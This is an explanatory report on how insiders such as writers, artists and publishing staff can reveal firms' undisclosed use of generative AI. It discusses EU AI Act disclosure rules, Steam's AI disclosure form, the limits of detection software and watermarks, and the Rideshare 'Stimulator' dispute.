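# Insider reporting as a way of detecting undisclosed AI use by firms

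## What counts as undisclosed AI use, and who counts as an insider

Many organisations now have to disclose when they have used artificial intelligence, especially generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request. A law, a court, a professional body, an online store or a private contract may require the disclosure. Breaches can come to light through insider reporting, in which someone who works or used to work for the organisation tells a manager, a regulator, a journalist or the public what happened. This report concerns insiders at firms that use AI, such as game studios, publishers and law firms, whereas much of the writing on AI whistleblowers concerns the laboratories that build it.

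In an invented case, a small studio sells a role-playing game through an online store, which asks on a form whether the game contains AI-generated content. A chatbot wrote about a third of the dialogue, but the producer ticks "no AI". One freelance writer, whose job was to tidy up the chatbot's lines, knows the answer is false.

The developer is the company that built the chatbot and supplies it to others, and the deployer is the studio, which uses the chatbot in its own product. The EU's AI Act makes nearly the same distinction but calls the developer a "provider". The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of answers for firms, defines a deployer as a body that uses an AI system under its own authority. That body remains the deployer when freelancers operate the system on its behalf, so the studio cannot pass its duty to the writer because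 the writer typed the prompts.

A disclosure rule is any binding requirement to reveal AI use, such as the question on the store's form. An undisclosed deployment is AI use that the deployer did not reveal even though a disclosure rule required it to. AI use that no such rule covered does not count, even if the deployer kept it secret.

The writer is an insider, meaning a current or former employee, contractor or freelancer who knows of the AI use through working for the deployer. A player who recognises chatbot prose is not an insider, even if certain of it. A detection channel is the route by which a breach first becomes known to someone who can act on it or publicise it. The channel is an insider's report if the writer emails the store, and a trace if a player finds a leftover chatbot reply in a tavern scene. A trace is a feature of the finished product that shows an outsider that AI was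 used to make it.

"Insider" here describes what a person knows and how they know it, whether or not any law protects them. Some laws cover nearly the same people. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the EU's whistleblower law, covers employees, the self-employed, people working under contractors and suppliers, former workers, and job applicants who learned of a breach while applying. Coverage elsewhere may be narrower. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists how to treat contractors as a central question for AI whistleblower protection.

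### Where disclosure rules come from

Some disclosure rules come from a statute or a court order. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required deployers to label deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When a judge orders lawyers to declare AI use in their filings, the court enforces the order.

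The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, exclude AI-generated fantasy novels from the text rule in Article 50, as well as ordinary advertising copy that makes no claims about matters such as health or consumer safety. Text also needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission expects the reviewer to have relevant knowledge, examine the substance and check the facts, and does not accept a spell-check or a cursory sign-off. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, the exemption no longer applies.

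One article can be legal and an identical one illegal, depending on what an editor did before publication. Whether a person reviewed the text is a process fact, meaning a fact about how something was made that the finished product does not show.

Professional duties bind members of a regulated profession, and the profession's regulator enforces them through discipline. These duties can require a member to disclose AI use even if they don't mention AI. For example, a lawyer may have to disclose it under the general duty to be honest with clients about the work and the bill.

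Platform rules are conditions that a store or marketplace sets and enforces for those who sell through it. Valve, which runs the PC games store Steam, has studios declare their use of generative AI and, according to its *Content Survey*, compares their answers with the game before release. In an early 2026 article carried by the technology site Stuff, two University of Melbourne academics found it unclear what happens to a studio that should have declared AI use and did not.

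Contracts are the remaining source of disclosure duties, and the other party enforces them by withholding payment, ending the agreement or suing. According to Kessler (2026), in *ハーパーコリンズなど米出版大手、本の紹介文をChatGPTで作成*, a Japanese-language account of reporting by WIRED, some literary agents now add clauses to stop anyone feeding unpublished manuscripts to chatbots. These clauses ban a use but don't require disclosure. A publisher that broke one would have a motive to stay silent, and would be obliged to disclose the breach only if another clause required it.

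Breaking a platform rule or a contract is not necessarily illegal. In the invented case, the store can delist the game because the studio gave it a false answer, but a public authority can act only if a statute covers the dialogue or the answer also misleads buyers in a way that consumer law forbids. The distinction also matters to the writer, because breaking a store's terms is not in itself a "breach" under the EU Directive. The Directive defines a breach as conduct that is unlawful under listed areas of EU law, including consumer protection, or that defeats the purpose of those rules.

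### Who hides the AI use, and from whom

The person best placed to report changes with the direction of the concealment.

| Who hides it | From whom | Example | Likely informant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm | Its customers | A studio sells chatbot dialogue as human writing | The studio's writers, artists and testers, past or present |
| A firm | Its authors or clients | A publisher has a chatbot write the text on a novel's back cover | Marketing and editorial staff |
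| A contractor | The firm that hired it | An agency delivers generated pictures as hand-drawn | The agency's own staff and subcontractors |
| A worker | The employer | A copywriter hands in text from a private chatbot account | Colleagues, or the worker |

A publisher that hides AI use from its authors is hiding it from business partners, who see more of the process than customers do but do not see the publisher's internal software. *Publishers Accused of Using AI Behind the Scenes as Authors Face Scrutiny* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that employees at three large US publishers told WIRED in October 2026 that AI was in use in marketing and communications. Kessler writes that staff described using ChatGPT and Claude for back-cover copy, promotional text and emails to literary agents, and that neither readers nor authors knew. These are employees' statements to a journalist.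 Whether any publisher broke a promise depends on what each author's contract required. An author might suspect that a chatbot wrote bland cover copy, but only staff could say so with any authority.

When a contractor hides AI use from the firm that hired it, the informant usually works for the contractor. The hiring firm may not be the deployer. The European Commission's Guidelines give the example of a company that commissions an advertisement and has no say over whether the agency uses AI. The agency is then the deployer, and its illustrators are the insiders. The client's art director is an outsider, but may notice that the sketches arrive suspiciously fast. EU law does not exclude the art director, because the rules adopted by the European Parliament and Council cover information about breaches at another organisation that someone deals with through work.

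Shadow AI is AI use that workers hide from their own employer. Because management is the deceived party, it has good reason to welcome a report. But the firm can break a disclosure rule without knowing it. If a writer hides their use of ChatGPT, a studio that ticks "no AI" in good faith has still filed a false answer. It is also less clear who counts as the deployer. The Commission does not treat employees as separate deployers because they act under the firm's instructions and control, which hardly describes someone defying a company ban.

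The person using shadow AI is often the only witness to it, but people do sometimes report wrongdoing they took part in. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers they studied had done so. But their cases come from lists of famous whistleblowers and mostly concern very large organisations. A copywriter who would have to confess to breaking the employer's policy is in a different position from an executive who exposes a company-wide fraud, so we can infer little about shadow AI from the figure.

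### Whistleblowing, leaks, complaints and grievances

Under the standard academic definition, from the researchers Marcia Miceli and Janet Near, whistleblowing occurs when a current or former member of an organisation discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the employer's control to someone who may be able to act. The legal scholar Katyal adopts this definition in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The word "illegitimate" makes it broad enough to cover a false answer on a store's form, which many statutes would not.

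Whistleblowers and insiders are overlapping groups, but some insiders keep quiet and some people commonly called whistleblowers are outsiders. At least 90% of the 30 people in Beri and Baker's sample worked for the organisation at fault, but two certainly did not: Harry Markopolos, the financial analyst who warned regulators about Bernard Madoff's fraud, and Erin Brockovich, who investigated water pollution by a California utility.

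A leak is an unauthorised release of information, usually to the press and often anonymous. It may concern wrongdoing or just a release date. An artist who sends a reporter the prompts behind a supposedly AI-free game is both leaking and whistleblowing. EU law allows for this overlap, since the recitals to the Directive extend protection, subject to conditions, to people who go public through the media, social media or trade unions as well as to those who report to an employer or an authority.

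An internal complaint is not always whistleblowing. The writer is reporting a breach if she tells the producer that the form is false, but raising a grievance if she tells the personnel department that she has lost half her hours to the chatbot. British law draws a similar distinction. *Whistleblowing for employees*, the UK government's guidance, says that personal grievances do not count as whistleblowing unless the particular case is in the public interest. *What is whistleblowing?*, by the UK whistleblowing charity Protect, warns that confidentiality is hard to keep in a grievance procedure, since fairness may require telling the accused person the basis of the complaint.

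A public grievance is an open complaint about one's own treatment. Disputes over AI tend to mix grievances with whistleblowing, because the firm may have replaced the informant with the same AI it failed to disclose. In August 2026 Stella Sacco, formerly lead writer on a driving game called Rideshare "Stimulator", posted on the social network Bluesky that the studio, Saber Interactive, had replaced her with ChatGPT. She added that the studio had used AI for the passengers' voices, and that either it had since changed direction or it was not disclosing this on Steam. Her complaint about losing her job is a grievance, but her suggestion that Saber may not be disclosing its AI use on Steam concerns anyone who might buy the game.

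A person who reports a breach out of resentment can still be protected. Under the Directive's recitals, a reporter's motives are irrelevant to protection, provided the person had reasonable grounds to believe the report was true. Member states may send a grievance to other procedures only if it is an interpersonal conflict that affects only the person complaining.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a studio uses AI for early drafts and people then replace all of it. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* reports that in January 2026 Valve narrowed its question on ready-made AI content to marketing material and content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players". Under that wording the studio has nothing to declare, so its silence doesn't count as undisclosed AI use. It would count if the studio's contract with a publisher required it to report any AI use.

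Studios seem unsure which uses of AI they need to disclose. Crystal Dynamics put an AI disclosure on the Steam page of its Tomb Raider remake while describing the final content as human-crafted. The commentary *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* pointed out that, if the description was right, Steam's rule did not require a disclosure. Valve's documentation may add to the confusion, since in March 2026 it still included a question about content made with AI help "during development". Workers may have a different view of which uses matter. *On Generative AI Usage in the Games Industry*, a manifesto by IWGB Game Workers and other European game workers' groups, treats concept art and trial translations that no player ever sees as being as much a concern as finished assets. Outsiders also have only the studio's word on whether people replaced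 every AI-written line.

A firm may say it always meant to disclose its AI use later, as Saber did in answer to Sacco. GamesRadar+'s *Saber finally adds AI disclosure to Rideshare Stimulator amid CEO's public feud* reports that chief executive Matt Karch made this claim on 13 August and denied that AI had replaced her. By the next day, the game's Steam page carried a disclosure. In it, Saber acknowledged AI voice generation, some AI localisation and AI-generated missions in an optional mode, but maintained that human writers had produced the main campaign. Neither Saber's earlier intention nor the reason Sacco lost her job has been proved.

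The classification depends on when disclosure was due, not on what the firm intended. Article 50 of the AI Act requires a label no later than when a person first encounters the content. Valve asks for its survey before it reviews a game's store page, so a studio with a public page should normally have answered already. But the game had not come out, and studios can revise their answers until Valve approves the page and the game for release. A breach before 14 August is possible, but nobody has shown one. Sacco's post plausibly brought the disclosure forward, since Karch had suggested that it would wait until the text was final.

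The last case is secret use that no rule required the firm to reveal. The Melbourne academics writing in Stuff found no clear AI disclosure on the Nintendo, PlayStation and Xbox stores, on mobile app stores, or on the PC stores Epic and GOG. If the invented studio had sold its game only on a console, the dialogue and the secrecy would be the same, but there would be no undisclosed deployment. The writer could still tell the press, which might count as whistleblowing under Miceli and Near's definition if the practice is illegitimate enough. It would be hard to find a breach to report under the EU Directive. Most of what publishing staff told WIRED about back-cover copy also belongs here, unless an author's contract required disclosure.

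## The argument that enforcement depends on insiders at the firms using AI

If a studio says that people rewrote every line a chatbot drafted, outsiders usually have to take its word for it. A writer who worked on the script does not. That difference is the starting point of the argument that disclosure rules depend on insiders at the firms that use AI. The argument has five premises:

1. Many breaches leave no reliable trace in the finished product.
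2. Audits, detection software and the labs that supply the AI do not fill the gap.
3. Someone inside the deployer knows about the AI use and knows that it breaks a rule.
4. Enough of these people report it.
5. The report reaches someone who can act on it.

Premises 1 and 2 explain why enforcement would need insiders, and premises 3 to 5 concern whether insiders meet that need. If the first two are true and any of the others is false, insiders are not enforcing the rule, and probably nobody else is either. Premises 1 and 2 come first because they depend mainly on how the rules are worded and what technology can detect. Later sections test premises 3 to 5 against cases and figures about what people know and do.

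Katyal made a similar argument about biased algorithms. Companies keep their code secret, the people it harms often cannot tell what happened to them, and whistleblower protection is one way around the secrecy. One of Katyal's examples is Christopher Wylie, who went public about the harvesting of roughly 50 million Facebook profiles to target political advertising. Wylie had worked not for Facebook but for Cambridge Analytica, the firm exploiting the data. Undisclosed AI use can take less expertise to report than a biased algorithm, since a freelance writer needs no technical knowledge to report that a chatbot wrote the dialogue, while it may take an engineer to explain why an algorithm discriminates.

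### Which breaches leave a trace

Whether an outsider can spot a breach depends on what the rule requires firms to disclose. Steam's disclosure form covers AI content that players will see or hear, and EU law requires a label on deepfakes. In both cases, any evidence is in the product. One of a game's thousands of players may find a chatbot's reply left in a scene or a six-fingered hand in a portrait. But a careful studio removes such traces before release, so they mostly expose careless firms.

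Other rules cover AI use at any stage of the work. A publisher's contract might require a studio to report AI concept art, or a judge might order lawyers to say whether AI helped draft a filing. Once an artist has repainted the sketch or a lawyer has rewritten the paragraph, the finished work may show no sign of AI use. A citation to an invented court case does reveal a lawyer's AI use, but it appears in a filing only if the chatbot made up the case and nobody checked.

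A breach can also be a mismatch between what a firm did and what it told someone. For example, a lawyer might bill a client for six hours of drafting when a chatbot did most of it in ten minutes. The lawyer's colleagues may know this, but neither the bill nor the finished contract shows both the hours claimed and the chatbot's role.

The hardest rules for an outsider to check are those that depend on how a firm did its work, and the best example is the EU's rule on AI-written text.

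### The EU's rule on AI-written text

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires a label on AI text about matters of public interest, unless the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. According to the European Commission (2026), the duty can cover an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, AI-altered corporate reports for investors, and storm warnings on a meteorological institute's social media page. The Commission's guidance is meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules (Stephenson Harwood, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

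A 2026 amendment to the Act, known as the AI Omnibus, kept the duty's start date of 2 August 2026. It gave extra time only to providers of generative AI systems already on the market, who had until 2 December 2026 to meet their separate duty to put machine-readable marks on their systems' output. A publisher that generated a text in July and published it in September therefore had to label it, unless the exception applied.

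Suppose two local news sites publish identical, unlabelled AI summaries of a council meeting. At the first site, an editor with the power to reject the piece checked the figures against the minutes. At the second, an editor only moved a comma, so only that site has broken the rule. A reader can see when each summary appeared and can usually find out who is responsible for it, because the Commission expects publishers to make that person's contact details public. But the reader cannot see whether anyone checked the figures. A wrong figure would be a hint that nobody did, but editors miss mistakes, and an unchecked summary may be accurate.

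The publisher's own records may not show whether anyone reviewed a text. The European Commission does not accept the mere existence of an editorial policy as review, yet its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which firms can sign to help demonstrate compliance, requires little more than a policy from deployers. Signatories have to name who holds editorial responsibility and outline the staff and procedures they devote to review, but they need not document the review of any individual text, so a publisher could follow the Code fully and have no record of whether anyone read a particular article. Media companies already subject to editorial standards can apply their existing procedures, as Munch (2026) points out in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations,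 including AI providers as well as deployers, had signed the Code by the end of July.

Proof could also come from sources other than insiders. The Commission expects firms outside the Code to show by other means that they comply, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. An authority could ask for the logs of a site's publishing software, which might show that a 900-word article went live forty seconds after the AI produced it. But the authority needs some reason to ask about that article and that site, so an insider may be more useful for prompting the request than for supplying the proof.

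Timing creates a similar problem with deepfakes. The Commission does not require labels on those generated before 2 August 2026, so whether a video needs a label can depend on the day it was made, which a viewer has no way of knowing.

Article 50(4) is a favourable example for the argument, but it is narrow. It doesn't cover novels or most advertising copy, and platform rules such as Steam's depend on the content that reaches the customer. Nobody can count the breaches that went unnoticed, so the word "many" in premise 1 is based on how the rules are worded.

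### Detection software

Detection software estimates from a text alone whether AI wrote it. Developers typically train a classifier on large samples of human and AI writing. The classifier learns statistical differences between them, such as how predictable each word is from the words before it, and uses these to score new texts. Whoever runs the tool sets the threshold score for counting a text as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human writing by mistake.

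The EU's Code calls this "forensic detection" because it works without any mark from the AI provider. When the European Commission published the Code in June 2026, the Code's drafters considered forensic detection too immature to meet the AI Act's quality requirements. They made it optional for providers, who may restrict the results to verified experts.

Even a good detector can be wrong in many of its flags when few of the texts it checks are AI-written. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If a fifth of 1,000 texts are AI-written, it flags 180 of the 200 AI texts and 8 of the 800 human ones, so about 96% of its flags are right. If only one text in fifty is AI-written, the same detector flags 18 of the 20 AI texts and about 10 of the 980 human ones, so only about 65% of its flags are right.

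Let *p* be the share of texts that AI wrote, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. The probability that AI wrote a flagged text is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The table applies this formula to 1,000 texts, again with invented figures.

| Share written by AI | AI texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
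|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 90% | 1% | 180 | 8 | 96% |
| 1 in 50 | 90% | 1% | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| 1 in 50 | 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 1 | 95% |
| 1 in 5 | 50% | 1% | 100 | 8 | 93% |

The third row shows a favourable case for the detector, in which its makers cut false flags to one in a thousand. A flag would then be strong evidence even where AI text is rare. The last row shows a possible case in which people edit AI drafts so heavily that the detector misses half of them, though a flag would still be worth taking seriously.

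Checking many texts from one firm also makes detection more reliable. At the original error rates, a publisher of 50 human-written articles would receive 0.5 false flags on average, while a publisher of 50 AI-written articles would receive about 45 flags. An investigator would be unlikely to confuse the two if the detector's errors are independent. They may not be, since a bland house style could trigger false flags repeatedly. Still, a firm that publishes large amounts of unedited AI text runs a real risk of exposure even without an insider.

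A detector is much less useful for enforcing a rule like Article 50(4). If it never made a mistake, and editors had properly reviewed nine in ten of the AI articles it flagged, only one flagged article in ten would break the rule, and the software could not tell which. Better detection would greatly help enforce a ban on AI text in a finished book, but it would not show whether an editor read an article or what a lawyer told a client.

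### Watermarks and provenance data

An investigator can look for a mark that the AI system left instead of guessing from style. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark generative AI output in a form that software can read. The Code generally calls for two layers of marking. One is metadata, information attached to a file, which the provider signs digitally so that tampering can be detected. The other is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the content itself. Metadata can form part of a provenance record, which shows where content came from and what happened to it.

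AI-generated plain text is hard to mark reliably. A Word document or PDF can carry metadata, but text on a web page or in a chat window cannot, so the European Commission's Code accepts a watermark alone. A common way to watermark text is to nudge the system's choices between equally suitable words so that they form a pattern, which a matching tool can then test for. The test needs enough words to work, and the Code exempts texts of under 200 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. That is roughly 150 English words, so a short blurb on the back of a novel may need no watermark. For longer plain text, the Code's drafters accept that reliability may be lower than for very long documents. Rewording a passage can also destroy the pattern.

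Much AI-assisted work needs no mark. The European Commission exempts grammar correction, AI translation and computer code. It also exempts material that stays inside the production process for films, games or advertisements, and requires a mark only on the final output. An AI sketch that a human artist later repaints can therefore stay unmarked throughout, although a contract might require the studio to report it.

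A deployer that wants to hide its AI use also has a reason to remove the mark. Providers that sign the Code must forbid customers from tampering with metadata, but a provider of open-source software only has to tell users that removing marks is bad practice. Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, says it is unclear who would be liable if someone stripped the marks from a deepfake and spread it online.

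Marks should nevertheless make some breaches easier to find. Signatories must offer tools for detecting their own marks and let regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers use them for free, though they may limit the tools for plain text to expert users like these. A reporter who suspects that an illustration involved AI could run it through several major providers' tools, and a positive result would be good evidence that AI made or altered it. A negative result would be much weaker evidence that AI wasn't used, because the studio could have used another system or removed the mark.

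Even a mark that survives shows only that the content came from an AI system. It does not identify the person who used the system, because the European Commission wants providers to leave information about the content's creator out of the marking process. It also does not show whether anybody reviewed the result. Provenance data could include an editing history, but the Guidelines do not require providers to keep a full one.

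### Audits and inspections

An auditor can look beyond the finished product to invoices for chatbot subscriptions, early drafts and staff emails, which might show that a studio used AI. A law can require such checks at regular intervals, as New York City does with bias audits of automated hiring tools. Article 50 relies instead on market surveillance authorities, which have to choose a few targets from a very large number of publishers, studios and advertisers.

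Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, question whether the AI Act's enforcement bodies have the expertise and funding they need, and argue that intermittent oversight leaves regulators poorly equipped. The paper is about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and raise problems that a chatbot writing news summaries does not. But intermittent oversight is a problem in both cases. Regulators who inspect a firm in March may learn nothing about who read the articles it published in June.

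Platforms can check every product, but they usually can't see how it was made. When Valve compares a studio's answers with the finished game, it can catch traces of AI use left in the game, but it cannot recover the first draft of a script.

Audits also need insiders. To find out whether an editor read an article, an auditor will probably have to ask the editor. Staff may answer more readily when an inspector asks than when they have to come forward alone, and an inspector with legal powers can check their answers against documents. Regular audits are therefore a serious alternative to relying on volunteers, if someone is willing to pay for them. Where nobody will pay, premise 2 holds for most process facts. It is weaker for firms that publish plenty of unedited AI text or images with their marks intact.

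### What lab staff and deployer staff can see

The labs could provide evidence about many firms, because one lab supplies AI to thousands of them. If the studio in the invented case used the lab's own chatbot service, the lab's servers handled every line of dialogue the chatbot produced. But the lab's staff can usually see only some of the facts that make up a breach.

| Fact | Staff of the lab | Staff of the deployer |
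|---|---|---|
| The firm used the AI system | Often, if it has an account with the lab | Those who used it or worked on its output |
| What the system produced | Possibly, if the lab kept logs | Those who prompted it or edited the results |
| What the firm published | Rarely | Most people on the project |
| What the firm promised customers or partners | Rarely | Managers, and staff who handle contracts or store pages |
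| Whether a person checked the text | Almost never | The reviewer and close colleagues |
| Whether other firms do the same | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Hidden dangers in the model itself | Some of them | Rarely |

Logs may be incomplete, because the European Commission's Code treats logging as an optional aid to detection and creates no general commitment to keep prompts. A provider that logs for this purpose may store only what the system produced, must let users control how long it keeps the data, and must delete the data once they have served their purpose. A provider with a log could check whether a suspicious passage matches something its system wrote, and so establish where the passage came from. But one of its employees would still have to learn that the studio had put the passage in a game and ticked "no AI" on a form, and that the store's rule covered the dialogue.

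The lab may not know which firm is using its model. If a studio uses a writing app whose maker buys access to the model, the lab deals with the app's maker. Gardhouse and colleagues describe information gaps between the companies that provide models, those that build systems on them and those that deploy the systems, and argue that AI agents widen these gaps. If the studio downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the lab may see nothing after that. Suppliers occasionally reveal useful information, as when a cloud company named some of its games customers, but a customer list does not show which games contain AI content or whether any rule required disclosure.

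Knowledge is divided among people inside the deployer too. The freelance writer knows that a chatbot wrote the dialogue, but it is the producer who knows what the studio put on the disclosure form. The writer can check, because Steam publishes the disclosure on the game's page. An author's contract, however, is private, so a marketing assistant who generates back-cover copy may not know that the publisher promised the author not to use AI. Someone inside usually knows about the use, but premise 3 also requires that person to know that it breaks a rule. The EU's Code may help, because signatories agree to make the staff and outside contractors who handle labelling aware of the disclosure duties, and anyone with that training will find it easier to recognise a breach.

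There is also a good case for looking to lab staff, because a lab can compare customers and a studio's employee cannot. If one marketing agency generated similar articles for 200 supposedly independent news sites, an analyst at the lab might notice the pattern, while each site's staff would see only their own pages. The lab's employees are also the most likely to know whether it has breached its own duties, for example by leaving out the machine-readable marks that Article 50(2) requires. Omitting them would make undisclosed AI use by all its customers harder to detect.

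Lab staff matter even more when the danger is in the model, because a game writer cannot know that a lab skipped a safety test or ignored a bad result. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists safety practices, testing before release and the sources of training data among the areas where the public lacks information about developers, and recommends whistleblower protection partly for that reason. Some recent laws are written specifically for lab staff. These are good reasons to protect lab staff, but they concern what developers do, and protecting lab staff does not help anyone find out whether a publisher's editor read an article.

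Technology may also replace insiders more easily at the labs than at deployers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. It proposes six methods, including whistleblower programmes, security features built into the chips, devices that monitor the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power consumption. Much of this technology is unfinished, but a project of that size has physical effects that can be measured. By contrast, a chatbot can write a page of dialogue for a role-playing game in seconds, and measuring power consumption would not reveal that the game contains it.

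Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. A large AI project needs many people, any of whom might report it. In a small studio, perhaps only the producer and one freelancer know that a chatbot is being used, and the freelancer may keep quiet in the hope of more work.

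## Video games: what staff revealed and what players found for themselves

Video games are a good test of the argument because Valve asks every studio that sells on Steam the same question about AI and publishes the answers. In several recent cases, the public learned about AI use that a studio had not declared there, sometimes from staff and sometimes from players who spotted traces of it.

### Steam's disclosure form

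In 2023 Valve was wary of games with AI-generated content, mainly for legal reasons. Kerr (2024), in *Valve welcomes AI games onto Steam*, reported that Valve changed its policy in January 2024 and would accept most of these games, as long as studios promised that they contained nothing illegal or infringing. Valve introduced the disclosure form with the new policy.

Studios fill in the form themselves. One part covers content made with AI in advance, such as a painted backdrop, and another covers content that AI generates during play. A studio that uses live generation must also describe the guardrails that stop the AI from producing illegal material.

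According to the games site GosuGamers, Valve narrowed the form in January 2026 to content "consumed by players", and gave as examples artwork, sound, narrative and localisation (translating a game and adapting it for another market). A studio therefore has to answer yes if it ships a chatbot's translation, but can answer no if it only uses AI to help its programmers write code.

Valve's guide to the form names no penalty for a false answer about AI. *New rules for AI-generated games on the STEAM platform*, a page from PRV, the Swedish patent office, warns that studios that break the rules risk losing their place on Steam, but this is the office's account, not Valve's. Customers can report a game to Valve for legal violations or "other problems". A player who suspects a missing AI label could presumably do so, but would need some evidence.

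### What the labels and surveys show

Ichiro Lambe of Totally Human Media counted Steam's AI labels in July 2025. PC Gamer reported that just under 20% of the games released so far that year had one. WN Hub's *A study reveals that 7% of the entire game catalog on Steam* reports that 7,818 of about 114,126 games in the whole catalogue had one, or 7%, up from 1.1% in April 2024. VGC's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* mistakenly treats nearly all of those 7,818 games as releases from the first half of 2025.

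The share has kept rising. In *Three years of AI on Steam*, the pseudonymous blogger fragwyz checked 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026 and found that about one new game in three had a label by the end of that period. The share was lower among unreleased games. In June 2026, 1,704 of the 8,700 titles (19.5%) at Steam Next Fest, an event for demos, disclosed AI use, according to Engadget's *Around a fifth of Steam Next Fest demos*. Some studios may not disclose until close to release, but the mix of games may also differ.

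Other studios disclose after release. Using archived copies of store pages, fragwyz found that 22% of the AI-labelled games with significant estimated revenue had added the label late, in one case by 20 months. Some of these studios may have broken the rule at launch, while others may have added AI content in an update. Many of the late labels appeared around January 2026, when Valve rewrote the form. The rewrite narrowed the rule, so it probably reminded studios of an existing duty rather than creating a new one. If so, the platform prompted those disclosures without a report from any insider or player.

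Surveys of people in the industry give higher figures for AI use. In a January 2026 survey, the organisers of the Game Developers Conference found that 36% of industry professionals used generative AI at work, the technology site TechSpot reported. The share was 30% at studios and 58% at publishers, support teams and marketing firms. By November the overall share was 40%, according to Lane's *40% of game developers use generative AI according to a new report* (2026). A research firm found that 94% of studios used AI, based on 101 confidential interviews with senior studio leaders, according to VGC's *Report finds that 94% of studios use AI* (2026).

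Steam's rule covers only what reaches players, and much of the AI use that people report never does. So even if 94% of studios use AI and only a third of new games have a label, most studios are not necessarily hiding something. The trade news site GamesIndustry.biz surveyed 826 people in the industry in March 2026. PC Gamer's *Major industry survey finds that, surprise surprise, 9/10 game devs* reports that the most common uses were brainstorming (9.3%) and code generation (9.1%), neither of which a studio has to declare. Translation (5.3%), asset generation (3.5%), voices (2.3%) and text (1.8%) were much less common.

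The percentages also measure different things. The 94% is a share of studios, the conference's figures are shares of workers, and Steam's are shares of games, many of them made by tiny teams that no research firm would interview. A studio may be using AI now on a game that it won't release until 2028. Suppose nine in ten studios use AI, and six of those nine use it only to write code, which doesn't require a label. If each studio releases one game, full compliance would produce only three labels for every ten games, so the gap doesn't show how many studios, if any, broke the rule.

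The GamesIndustry.biz survey is more useful as evidence of what workers think about disclosure. It found that 88.4% of respondents wanted Valve to require studios to declare any use of generative AI. When asked about limiting the rule to content that players consume, 48.7% disagreed and 32.1% agreed. Carcasole reports in *New Survey Shows 9/10 Game Workers Disagree With Epic CEO Tim Sweeney* that 76.8% said they would disclose AI used only in concept work, and 70.8% would disclose administrative use. These are statements of intent, and most of the respondents do not use AI. One respondent wrote that studios declare AI use only because players currently care, and will stop when players no longer do.

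The sample leans towards small studios. Nearly 65% of respondents worked at studios with fewer than 50 people, and about 20% at companies with more than 250. A quarter were executives or senior leaders. About two-thirds said their studio didn't use generative AI, which is hard to reconcile with the 94% from the confidential interviews. The difference in studio size may explain part of the gap. Some workers may also not know what colleagues in other departments are doing. That would weaken premise 3, though only one person needs to know about the AI use to report it.

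### The dispute over Rideshare "Stimulator"

Saber Interactive and the studio Unigine announced Rideshare "Stimulator" with a trailer on 30 July 2026. Stella Sacco saw it on 11 August and posted her complaint about ChatGPT, the AI voices and the missing Steam label. GamesRadar+'s *Saber Interactive "replaced me with ChatGPT midway through development"*, published the same day, reports that she had made a similar complaint on 21 December 2023 without naming the game. Given the old post, she probably didn't invent the grievance after seeing the trailer, but the post isn't evidence of what Saber did after taking her off the project.

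By 12 August Saber had denied replacing any writer with AI "for Rideshare or any other game". In a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Saber Interactive denies replacing writer with ChatGPT on its new driving game* (2026), it said that real people had written the whole story and that its writing staff had tripled since 2023. It also acknowledged using AI in an experimental free-ride mode, because that mode had an infinite number of passengers. PC Gamer's reporter objected that "story" might mean just the basic plot, which would leave open how the dialogue was written.

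Sacco replied that Saber had taken her off the game so that ChatGPT could write the remaining text, including planned post-release updates. She added that the plans might have changed since. She said her manager had repeatedly argued for keeping her, but that an executive had insisted that players love new technology and that AI would be good marketing.

On 13 August chief executive Matt Karch sent a much angrier statement to the outlet This Week in Video Games. He accused Sacco of violating a confidentiality clause and said that "someone more talented" had replaced her and that Saber had dismissed her a few months later for various reasons. He wrote that, in retrospect, he would have been happy to replace her with AI. He also said that he had never spoken to her or seen her, while Sacco said she had warned him in December 2023 that players hated AI, according to WN Hub's *The CEO of Saber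 Interactive addresses allegations* (2026). These two statements contradict each other unless she warned him in writing.

Karch's accusation that Sacco "revealed this before we were ready" partly supports her account, because it implies that there was something to reveal. But "this" may mean only the AI use that Saber had already acknowledged, not the claim about her job. The accusation is also a serious one for a games worker. Rockstar Games said it dismissed staff in 2025 for leaking confidential information, and it is uncertain whether the law would protect a writer in Sacco's position.

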